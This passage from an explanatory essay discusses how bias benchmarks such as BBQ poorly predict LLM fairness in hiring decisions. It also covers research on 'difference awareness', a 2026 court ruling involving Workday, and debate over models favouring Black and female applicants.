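Limited evidence suggests that such tests may not predict decisions well. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sorokovikova and colleagues that compared three tasks and found negligible bias in answers to benchmark questions but pronounced bias in advice on salary negotiations. They also cite Bai and colleagues, who found that models that pass explicit tests of bias can still rely on stereotypes when comparing two candidates. This is not very surprising, since recruiters want a model to choose between candidates, while BBQ often counts declining to choose as correct.

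A good benchmark score is weak evidence that a model will screen applicants fairly, so employers and software vendors have to test their own prompts. They also have a legal reason to do so. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge ruled in June 2026 that Workday must face claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers.

### When treating groups differently is correct

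Changing someone's group should sometimes change a model's answer, contrary to what a counterfactual test assumes. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, give the example of compulsory military service in the United States, which applies to men but not women. They tested ten models on 16,000 questions about whether to distinguish between groups, some of which depended on facts and others on values. They found that recognising relevant differences is a separate aspect of fairness, and that existing methods of reducing bias can make models worse at it.

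*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) argues that models may recognise differences between groups but default to equal treatment because it is a simpler rule. It proposes having the model identify which differences are relevant before making a decision. This improved results for ten models on four benchmarks.

A hiring model that ignores everything connected with sex might treat a year of maternity leave on a résumé as an unexplained gap in employment and mark the applicant down. A test that changed only the name would not detect the problem, because a man with the same unexplained gap would also lose points. Karvonen and Marks's edit could conceivably cause such mistakes, and MMLU is not designed to find them.

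The advantage that many models give to Black applicants and women is harder to justify. One could defend it as compensation for discrimination elsewhere. Tamkin and colleagues leave the question of such preferences to companies, governments and others, while Gao and colleagues consider a systematic preference in either direction unfair. Even supporters of affirmative action have reason to object to this version of it, because nobody chose its size or purpose. In Karvonen and Marks's experiments, the advantage depended on whether the prompt described the company and whether the model had to explain its decision, neither of which is related to how much discrimination an applicant has faced.
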